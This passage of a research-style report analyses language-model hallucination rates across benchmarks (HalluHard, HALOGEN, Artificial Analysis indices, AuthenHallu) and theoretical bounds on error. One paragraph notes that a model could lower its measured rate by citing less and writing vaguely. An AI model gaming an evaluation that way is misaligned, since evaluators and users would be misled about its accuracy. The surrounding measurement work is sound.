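On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. Models with search mostly cited papers that exist. Subtracting the faulty references from the overall rates leaves the share of claims that cited a real paper correctly but attributed something to it that the judge could not find there. Search barely changed this share for GPT-5.2, from 47% to 46%, but reduced it from 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5.

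Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that cannot open a paper has only the title and perhaps the abstract, and fills in the rest. The researchers also observe that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT more research papers, so part of Opus 4.5's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

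Citing a real paper that does not support the sentence is worse for a reader than citing an invented one, because it is harder to catch. A reader can discover an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to find out that it does not support the sentence.

### Later turns, reasoning effort and obscure facts

On the three citation subjects, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since a model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. They found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256.

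Repeated references seem too rare to explain the whole rise for most models. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, the model playing the user was told to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions are harder to answer from memory. In coding, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because users start by asking for a whole program and end by asking for a fix to one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

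They also varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions, without search.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims hallucinated | Claims extracted | Different references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
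| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Turning reasoning on made a large difference to GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but increasing the effort further had no consistent effect. The rise from low to medium effort could easily be chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and errors tend to cluster within conversations. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, but the model made more checkable claims at high effort, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 550 to about 650.

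A separate experiment used 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a painting by Abir Karmakar. Others were about invented things, such as an artwork called *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, a test that uses only invented names will underestimate how often a model hallucinates about real but obscure subjects.

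Models also abstained much more often on these short questions than in long answers. In a long answer, a model always has something it can say, so it can fill a gap with a plausible detail without being asked about it directly.

### Should the test allow search?

Model developers often object to closed-book tests because their products come with search. This objection is strong for short questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little left to improve. A closed-book test measures such a model without search, and few people use it that way.

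The reply is that a model can't look up every statement it makes. A long answer might contain 40 claims but rest on three or four searches, and the reader usually can't tell which claims were looked up and which came from memory. HalluHard partly supports this reply, since neither model's hallucination rate fell below 29% on any of the three citation subjects, even with search. It doesn't isolate this problem, though, because the models may also have misreported sources they did look up.

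A simple calculation shows why both rates matter. Suppose a model gets 2% of the claims it looks up wrong and 20% of the claims it makes from memory, and looks up three-quarters of them. Its overall rate is

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 6.5\%$$

More than three-quarters of the model's errors come from the quarter of its claims that it did not look up. Getting it to search more often would therefore help, while improving the search tool would hardly make a difference.

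A buyer should give most weight to a test of the system as it will run, with its search tool if it has one. The closed-book rate is still worth knowing because it shows what happens when the search returns nothing useful or the model doesn't search.

### OpenAI's own figures

In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 models and some older ones, with and without browsing, on FActScore and two sets of questions from LongFact, the benchmark introduced alongside SAFE. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven models. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, no rate is above 5.7%, but that chart leaves out two of the seven models, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, so search may not account for the whole difference.

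The lowest closed-book rates on these tests are around 1%, compared with more than 50% on HalluHard, even though all of them ask for long answers. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to subject matter, because LongFact asks about topics that the web covers thoroughly. HalluHard also requires a correct citation for every claim it grades. A low rate on LongFact is good evidence of accuracy on well-known topics but little evidence of accuracy on obscure ones.

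OpenAI's figures for its late-2026 models are harder to interpret. The company announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with results from an internal hallucination test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the announcement first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back.

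An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Noise of that size matters little for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as Astra's entire rate. The improvement over Sol looks more reliable, because Astra was more than seven points lower in both versions. According to a disclaimer on the announcement, scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort, so people using the default setting may see more errors.

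Forlini reports these figures as hallucination rates without saying whether they are shares of claims or of responses. If 4.2% is a share of claims, an answer with 40 claims would contain between one and two errors on average. If it is a share of responses, only about one answer in 24 would contain any. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Until OpenAI publishes those details, buyers can use the figure to see that Astra improved on Sol on this test, but not to predict errors.

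### Hallucinations in real conversations

HalluHard's follow-up questions come from a model, and real users may ask different things. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built the AuthenHallu dataset from conversations people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. They started with a public collection of a million conversations and kept those in English with exactly two questions and two answers. They left out topics that mostly involved writing stories or code, which are hard to grade objectively. Then they grouped the remaining conversations by topic and picked 400 typical ones, taking more from the larger groups.

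Human annotators found hallucinations in 163 of the 400 conversations (41%) and in 251 of the 800 answers (31%). If errors were independent across answers, a rate of 31% per answer would have affected about 53% of conversations. The actual share was lower because 88 conversations had a hallucination in both answers. A model that fails on a subject once is likely to fail on it again, so finding one error is a good reason to distrust the rest of the conversation. Hallucinations were most common in mathematics and number problems, where they appeared in 60% of answers.

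Ren and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than most. They counted a reply as a hallucination when a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, because the reply did not fit the request. Of the 251 hallucinated answers, 85 did not fit the request, 9 contradicted something in the conversation, and 157 conflicted with facts. Those 157 were about 20% of all answers, which is the better figure to compare with other tests.

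The labels are also uncertain. Three annotators graded the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One of them graded the other 200 alone. The models are more than three years old, and their answers averaged only about 100 words. Current models would probably do much better on the same questions, but people now ask them for longer and more difficult work. AuthenHallu is therefore more useful for showing how errors cluster than for estimating today's rate.

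### What a claim count misses

HalluHard instructs its judge to extract from legal answers only specific statements with a citation attached. The judge therefore does not grade an uncited sentence such as "Courts have generally taken a flexible approach here", even if it is misleading, nor does it grade hedges and expressions of uncertainty. A model could lower its measured rate by citing less and writing more vaguely, which would make its answers less useful and no more accurate. Publishing the number of checkable claims per answer alongside the rate would reveal this.

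A judge also can't check a claim against a source it can't open, and many court records and journal articles are behind paywalls. HalluHard's judge records these cases as technical failures, not hallucinations. This rule could hide some fabrications, because an invented web address usually leads to a "page not found" error, which the judge's instructions list as a technical failure. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. Evaluators should report how many claims went unchecked and have a person look at some of them, since the unchecked claims may well have a different error rate from the rest.

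Hallucination rates don't count omissions. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and the answer gives the correct dose and timing, with a correct citation for each, but leaves out that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Every claim is true, so the hallucination rate is zero. Some benchmarks also measure recall, the share of the important facts that an answer includes. Fan and colleagues do not, arguing that grading a fixed number of claims per answer stops models from gaining an advantage by saying less. Fixing the number makes rates easier to compare, but it doesn't reveal a missing warning. Before the model is tested, someone who knows the subject has to list what a good answer must contain.

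## How much of the gap between constrained and open-ended rates is real

Models probably make more false statements in open-ended text than on constrained tasks, but figures like those in *LLM Hallucination Statistics 2026* can't show how many more, because the questions, models and units differ between figures. *LLM Hallucination Statistics 2026* (Elad, 2026) gives hallucination rates of below 2% for summaries, 10% to 20% for closed-domain question answering and 40% to 80% for open-ended generation, without naming a source for any of these ranges.

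### The headline rates side by side

| Task | Rate | Unit counted | Tools or text allowed | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article (Vectara) | 13.6% | Summaries | The article | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Short expert questions (AA-Omniscience) | 88% | Responses that were not correct | None | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Short expert questions (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 4.2% | Responses that were not correct | None | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |
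| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 75% | Questions | None | o4-mini, 2025 |
| Long answers with citations, and code (HalluHard) | 60% | Claims, but responses for code | None | Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 |
| The same | 30% | The same | Web search | Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 |
| OpenAI's internal test | 4.2% | Not published | Not published | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Choosing different pairs of rows can produce almost any gap. Open-ended work looks 46 points worse if we compare Gemini 3 Pro's summaries to Claude Opus 4.5's long answers without search, but 58 points better if we compare Gemini 3 Pro's answers to short questions with Opus 4.5's long answers using search. In both comparisons, the two rows differ in model, subject, unit and what the model could look up, as well as in the form of the answer. Even the two figures of 4.2% can't be compared, because OpenAI hasn't published the unit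 for GPT-6 Astra's.

Only the two HalluHard rows use the same model and the same starting questions. Their rates differ by 30 points because of web search. The model wrote long answers both times, so this difference doesn't measure the gap between constrained and open-ended tasks.

### Where "15% to 52%" comes from

Articles about hallucination often quote a range of 15% to 52%. Voss applies it to complex reasoning and open-domain questions and gives no source. Elad uses it first for a benchmark of 37 models, then for average rates across domains, and later for commercial models in "enterprise benchmarks". Elad credits a company called Dextra Labs for a list of results that runs from 15% for Grok 4 to 52% for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

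The rates in Elad's list almost certainly come from a much simpler test. In *AI Hallucination*, an article on the research site AIMultiple, Dilmegani describes asking 37 models 60 questions about CNN news stories and finding rates above 15% even for the latest ones. The matching number of models is weak evidence, because HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* also covers 37 models, with GPT-5 in first place instead of Grok 4. The rates are better evidence, because every one in Elad's list is a rounded number of sixtieths: 9 wrong answers out of 60 make 15%, 10 make 17%, 11 make 18% and 31 make 52%. Values that 60 questions cannot produce, such as 16%, 19% and 21%, never appear.

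In that test, each model received the article and had to answer from it alone with one word, one number or "not given". One question asked in which century oil painting spread to Northern Europe. The article mentioned only the Middle Ages, so naming any century counted as a hallucination. Dilmegani wanted questions that required exact retrieval "rather than generalized reasoning". The range therefore measures hallucination on a constrained, grounded task, not in complex reasoning.

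The figure is also imprecise as a measure of retrieval. Grok 4's nine errors in 60 questions are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%, and it made only one fewer error than the models at 17%. The test counted misreading a number the same as inventing one.

AIMultiple has since replaced the test with one described in Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*. The new test hides a company transcript in a very long text and presents a claim about a figure that the transcript never mentions, so the only right answer is "not mentioned". In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 failed on about 2% of the 204 questions and GPT-5.4-mini on 67%, although the smaller model had a quarter as much text and could give the same short answer.

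### The same models on several tasks

Running the same models through several tasks at least removes the differences between models. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) ran 14 models through nine tasks and collected about 150,000 responses. The models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. These are GPT-4's rates on the six tasks that called for an answer (the other three called for a refusal).

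| Task | GPT-4's rate | What the grader checked |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news story | 3% | Claims against the story |
| Writing a program | 4% | Whether the imported packages exist |
| Simplifying a passage | 5% | Claims against the passage |
| Writing a biography | 13% | Claims against Wikipedia |
| Counting and listing items that meet a condition | 63% | Listed items against a reference list |
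| Answering yes or no, with a reason | 86% | The yes or no |

The most constrained answer format, yes or no, has the highest hallucination rate, while writing a program, which is free text, has one of the lowest. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of format. The 4% rate for programs covers only package names, so an invented function inside a real package would not count.

The yes-or-no questions came from earlier research on hallucination and included whether a number such as 7,411 is prime and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to all the others. Flipping a coin would have given a hallucination rate of about 50%, and RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, had a rate of 39%. GPT-4 must have consistently favoured the wrong answer on these questions, so its 86% rate is a poor guide to yes-or-no questions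 in general.

Summaries and biographies make a fairer comparison, because both are free text and their rates both count claims. The ten-point difference between them mostly reflects whether the model had a source to work from and the change of subject. The difference is approximate, because the automatic checker for summaries agreed with human labels on 91% of 100 sampled claims, so a measured rate of 3% could easily be wrong by a few points.

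Ravichander and colleagues also found that a model's ranking on one task often poorly predicted its ranking on another. Summarising and simplifying were an exception, probably because both depend on keeping to a supplied text. Rates vary widely even among similar tasks. On HalluWorld, the benchmark of simulated environments, they range from 0.3% to 24.5% depending on the type of question.

Google DeepMind's FACTS leaderboard is a newer suite that scores the same models in several settings. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models did substantially better with search than from training data alone, and that accuracy on tasks involving images was below 50%. The search comparison again changes the tools, not the answer format. Accuracy also doesn't translate directly into a hallucination rate, because an answer can fall short by leaving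 something out. The article says GPT models made fewer errors but sometimes gave less complete answers, while Gemini models covered more.

### The same material with and without options

The most direct test would be to ask a model the same questions twice, once with a list of options and once without. Artificial Analysis has most of what this test needs. Its Decision Index is mainly for decision models, which choose from a fixed list and give each option a probability without writing any text. One part of the index, AA-Omniscience-Decision, adapts Artificial Analysis' own open-answer test. Another, HLE-MultiChoice, consists of the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Both include an "I don't know" option, worded in ten different ways. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current form of the index in November, it also scored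 ordinary language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

Neither that announcement nor the company's December update gives any model's hallucination rate both with and without options, so neither measures the effect of adding them. The company does chart a non-hallucination rate for each of the two option-based tests.

Comparing scores on HLE-MultiChoice with scores on the full exam would not show how much the answer format affects hallucination rates. According to Scale Labs, 24% of the exam's questions, or about 600, are multiple-choice, and HLE-MultiChoice leaves out those with images. It therefore lacks most of the exam's questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones it includes. AA-Omniscience-Decision is a better starting point because it adapts questions that originally had no answer options.

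The index does show how much abstaining can change the result on a fixed list. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) compares two versions of Subquadratic's decision model. On HLE-MultiChoice, the newer version attempted 22% of questions, down from 50%, and got 2% of all questions right, down from 9%. The headline rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, fell from 41% to 20% because the model abstained more, but the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 82% to about 91%.

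Constrained answers look much less reliable when they come in batches. AA-Paperclip, another part of the index, asks for five decisions and ten extracted facts from each résumé, receipt, invoice or research paper. Drex Max v1.1, a decision model from Nace AI, got 97% of individual answers right but all 15 right on only 63% of documents. Independent errors would give almost exactly the same result:

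$$0.97^{15} \approx 0.63$$

The same performance can be reported as an error rate of 3% per answer or 37% per document, so the choice of unit alone can create a large gap.

### Changing only the request

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how models respond to programming requests that nobody could fulfil. They wrote 270 of them, such as a request to use a package that doesn't exist or an algorithm that would break a known mathematical limit, and gave them to 17 openly available models. The models wrote code that relied on something false or impossible in 54% of responses and refused in 31%. (The rest were mostly harmless corrections, such as fixing a misspelled package name.)

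Each request came in one of ten wordings. Requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example" had a hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 43% for "I'm learning" and 44% for "Quick question". Dasu and colleagues estimate the gap at 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). They suggest that models object less when a task sounds like approved, routine work.

The true effect is probably smaller than the measured one. Each request had only one wording, so comparing wordings means comparing different requests, and the documentation group had only 23. The request explained 34% of the variation in results, compared with 15% for the model. Judging by the published intervals, the rates for ten wordings would typically span about 17 points even if wording had no effect. However, the ordering held after an adjustment for the type of request, and the three wordings with the lowest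 rates all sound like a person asking for help, which makes it more likely that some of the effect is real.

Another comparison from the same experiment is more convincing. The researchers made small edits to 91 of the impossible requests to make them solvable, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. The hallucination rate on these was 5%. The 54% rate covers all 270 impossible requests, not only those 91, but that mismatch is unlikely to explain a 49-point difference. Both versions asked for free-form code, so the rate can change a lot while the task stays equally open-ended.

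Wording also affects which answer a model picks from a fixed list. AA-Symmetry, the part of the Decision Index that tests consistency, reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates a yes-or-no question. In November, Artificial Analysis found that one decision model, Clef, kept the same answer across all versions on only 67% of questions, while Mammoth 27B did so on 99%. Mammoth was consistent partly because it repeatedly chose "I don't know".

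In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied how strict the citation requirements were in requests for academic writing. They generated 36 documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, then checked the references against bibliographic databases. Documents written under stricter requirements contained more invalid or inconsistent references, while those from unconstrained prompts more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. With an average of only nine documents per system, the experiment is better evidence that the type of error changes than of the size of the change.

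The choice of what to count is especially important here, because a grader who checked only references would conclude that the stricter prompts made hallucination worse, even if checking only conceptual claims might show that they reduced it. Zhao and colleagues found that a date window sharply cut the share of confirmed references, but that finding has the same limitation because it covers only references.

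### How far constraint itself lowers the rate

No published study reliably measures how much constraint alone changes the hallucination rate. In comparisons that held more factors fixed, the large differences came from changes other than constraint. Search halved Opus 4.5's published average on HalluHard, and giving models a request that had a solution cut the rate by 49 points in the code experiment. Someone who turns an open-ended task into a multiple-choice one should not expect the rate to fall from 60% to a few percent.

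A list of options does have one predictable effect, which is that some guesses will be right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of questions, guesses on a share $g$ of the rest and abstains otherwise. If it guesses blindly among $n$ options, the share of all questions it answers wrongly is

$$(1-k)\,g\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A model that can answer 60% of questions without guessing, and always guesses on the rest, will be wrong on about 40% of open questions, because blind guesses almost never succeed there. With four options, a quarter of its guesses will be right by chance, so it will be wrong on 30%. The ten-point improvement is real in that fewer answers are wrong, but people who rely on the extra correct answers are benefiting from chance, since the model has no more knowledge than before.

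Options could help further by reminding a model of something it failed to recall, or by ruling out an answer it would otherwise have invented. They could also cause errors if a plausible wrong option leads the model to answer when it would have abstained. The existing evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Short answers lower the share of responses with an error because they contain fewer claims.

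### An experiment that would isolate it

Researchers could measure the effect of answer format by giving the same version of a model the same 1,000 questions in three forms: with a list of options that includes "I don't know", with a request for a one-line answer, and with a request for a paragraph that has to cover the fact in question. They would keep the reasoning effort and the instruction about abstaining the same. In each form, they would grade only that fact and report the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. They would count other false claims in the paragraph separately, so that longer answers didn't automatically raise the main error rate.

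The wrong options should be plausible, such as mistakes that models made on the one-line version. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help distinguish knowledge from luck, since a model that is guessing is unlikely to pick the right answer every time. Some lists should leave out the right answer, and some questions should be about things that don't exist, to test whether offering options makes the model choose one.

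The researchers would then repeat all three forms with a source passage supplied, to see whether the answer format still matters when the model has the facts in front of it. Comparing summaries with closed-book biographies can't show this. To find out which errors the format prevents, they could use the categories from the PRISM benchmark (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which separates missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions.

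Using the same questions in each form also makes the result more precise. If two forms led to different verdicts on 20% of the 1,000 questions, the difference between their rates would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each form and rates near 30%, the margin would be about four points, and the sets might differ in difficulty.

Grading needs particular care because a program can mark a chosen option exactly, while a judge model has to interpret a paragraph. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of correct paragraphs, the experiment would appear to show that open-ended answers cause more hallucinations even if they didn't. Researchers should have people grade a random sample of answers from every answer form without seeing the judge's verdicts, then correct each rate for the judge's errors before comparing them.

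## Why open-ended answers contain more errors

Open-ended answers contain errors so often largely because they usually make more claims than constrained ones. The individual claims in long answers also tend to be less reliable, which the number of claims doesn't explain. The evidence on why this happens is more mixed, and much of it comes from small or old models.

### More claims, more chances to be wrong

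Suppose each claim is wrong with probability $e$, and errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes the others neither more nor less likely to be wrong. The chance that all $n$ claims in an answer are right is $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. Half of all answers contain an error at about 34 claims if 2% of claims are wrong, at 69 claims if 1% are wrong, and at 693 if 0.1% are wrong. To keep 95% of 40-claim answers free of errors, a model would need an error rate of about 0.13% per claim.

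On AA-Paperclip, Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of single answers right and passed 63% of documents, as the formula predicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 99% of single answers right and passed 92% of documents, according to Artificial Analysis, while the formula predicts 86%. Haiku's errors may cluster in a few documents, but rounding could also explain the difference. A reported accuracy of 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, for which the formula predicts pass rates from 80% to 93%.

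Drex made all five decisions correctly on 71% of documents and extracted all ten facts correctly on 88%. If errors were independent, that would mean about 93.4% accuracy per decision and 98.7% per fact, which averages to the reported 97%. The assumption of independence therefore fits Drex's results well. But these were separate short answers, and claims in running text are more likely to depend on each other.

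Dependence between claims can greatly change the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose a 40-claim answer discusses ten court cases, with four claims about each, and the four are always all right or all wrong. If 2% of claims are still wrong overall, only 18% of answers contain an error, though each of those has at least four. If all 40 claims were right or wrong together, 2% of answers would contain an error.

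The share of answers that contain an error also depends on how errors are spread across topics. If a model makes no errors on half of its topics and gets 4% of claims wrong on the other half, its average is still 2%, but about 40% of its answers contain an error, compared with 55% if the error rate were the same on every topic. Anyone who needs the response-level rate should therefore measure it directly instead of calculating it from the claim-level rate.

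### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google. The share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contained eight to nine times as many unsupported claims as the 100-word ones.

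One possible explanation is that a model first uses the facts it has learned best, then moves on to facts it has learned less well. To test this, researchers compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with 400-word texts split evenly between two parts. Both conditions covered the same parts of life in equal amounts overall. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the split texts. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4% in the split texts and 82.5% in the single-topic texts.

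The length of the preceding text had almost no effect on accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on someone's career after a section on their early life, the career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however long the earlier section was. This is good evidence that the model ran out of reliable material on these subjects. The automatic checker matched human judgments on only 89% of claims, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact rates. Repeating the experiment on current models would be useful, since they may be better at leaving out claims they are likely to get wrong.

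If models use their best-known facts first, later claims should be wrong more often. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, the first sentence was 97% accurate and later sentences about 91%. However, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in hallucinated claims towards the end of answers, although it cites earlier research that did find one. Its clearest results come from answers of up to 12 claims, which may be too short for a model to run out of facts.

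### Errors that build on earlier errors

A false statement early in an answer becomes part of the input for the text that follows. A model that has invented a legal precedent might then invent the judge and the reasoning. Experimental results differ on how often early errors cause later ones.

Zhao and colleagues planted an error in the first sentence of each biography, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than it was without the error. In biographies with no planted error, a claim was only slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), and there was no clear effect on later claims. But a wrong birthday has little bearing on an actor's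 career, so this experiment is weak evidence about text in which each step relies on the one before.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers tested more than 50 models on tasks with one long correct answer, such as multiplying matrices, so they could grade every part without a judge model. When 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, later parts were right only about half the time. This could be because some problems are harder than others. The scoring also compares answers position by position, so skipping one item can make everything after it count as wrong.

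To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the researchers used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). In this task, one error gives no logical reason for another. They changed earlier parts of the model's answer and had it write a later part again. Adding errors made the later part less accurate, and correcting existing errors made it more accurate, though by a smaller amount. Errors across the whole answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items. Longer answers were also less accurate, even with the same share of earlier errors, but 95% of that effect appeared within the first 67 items.

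Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They rewrote the conversation history to control how many earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate models were at turn 100. They graded only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an inherited mistake didn't count against it. Larger models were no more resistant, but reasoning models were unaffected.

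These results may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues planted one small error in an answer with about 60 claims, while the other two teams varied the share of errors across a long history. A single error may do little harm, while a text full of errors leads the model to make more. The evidence for this effect is strong on repetitive tasks without reasoning, but much weaker for ordinary prose. The effect could partly explain why hallucination rose over the turns of HalluHard conversations.

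### More ways to be wrong

A blind guess is more likely to be wrong when there are more possible wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which develops their 2025 paper, proves more generally that a model unable to tell valid statements from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are wrong answers picked at random. The model's own probabilities decide how to sort them. If a question has $w$ possible wrong answers, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/w$. The theorem is then

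$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{v}{w} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. The number of valid answers to a question is $v$, including "I don't know" if the training text uses it. If the numbers of valid and wrong answers vary between questions, $v$ is the largest number of valid answers to any of them and $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of them. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that passes the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

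The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If a wrong statement is sorted as valid, the model gives it a probability above $1/w$ and so produces it at least that often. If valid statements are sorted as wrong, the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/w$, which is the threshold. A calibrated model has about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does, and valid statements account for at most $v/w$ of it, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid and wrong statements each make up half of the test.

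Suppose the answer to a question is missing from the training text and can't be worked out, so the model sorts no better than a coin flip and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. Suppose also that the training text always gives an answer, so $v=1$. For a birthday, with 364 wrong dates, the bound is

$$2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}-\delta \approx 99.7\%-\delta$$

For a yes-or-no question, with one wrong answer, it is

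$$2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac11-\delta = 0-\delta$$

An error rate can't be negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the yes-or-no question, though a model that guessed would still be wrong half the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. In this example, that bound is 50% for two options and 75% for four, the same error rates as blind guessing.

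The number of possible wrong answers matters most when a model lacks the fact and answers anyway. It does not explain why long answers would be less accurate than short ones, because a birthday has 364 wrong dates whether it appears in a one-line reply or a biography.

### Facts that appear only once in training

Some facts can't be inferred from others, so a model either learns them from its training text or has to guess. Kalai and colleagues use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

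The birthdays that appear once are a clue to how many birthdays the model has never seen. They aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. If a fifth of the examples in a large random sample appear only once, then roughly a fifth of new examples drawn from the same source will not be in the sample. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

The full bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%. With $N$ training examples and a 99% chance of holding, it is

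$$\text{err} \ge 0.20-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

For 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%, minus any miscalibration. For 10,000 examples, the sampling correction alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative.

In the proofs published with the article, Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model could keep its error rate down to the share of facts seen once multiplied by $L/(L+1)$, apart from a small sampling correction. Here $L$ is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The multiplier is one half for yes-or-no questions and 364/365 for birthdays. If 20% of facts appeared once, the model could keep its error rate to about 10% on yes-or-no questions and about 20% on birthdays.

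The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, that facts follow no pattern, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same mix of subjects as the training text covers. Errors in the text and multiple ways of writing a fact would probably make hallucination worse. Calibration is the most important assumption. Pretraining encourages it, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training can remove it, so the bound doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished assistant.

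Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled how often each fact appeared in training to test how hallucination varies with the share of facts seen only once. In very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, hallucination rose from about 0% to 50% as that share rose from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate can stay below the share because miscalibration reduces the lower bound on hallucination. They found a similar relationship in four small language models trained on invented biographies. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original version of the bound, reviewed the paper for the journal, so the paper is not a fully independent check.

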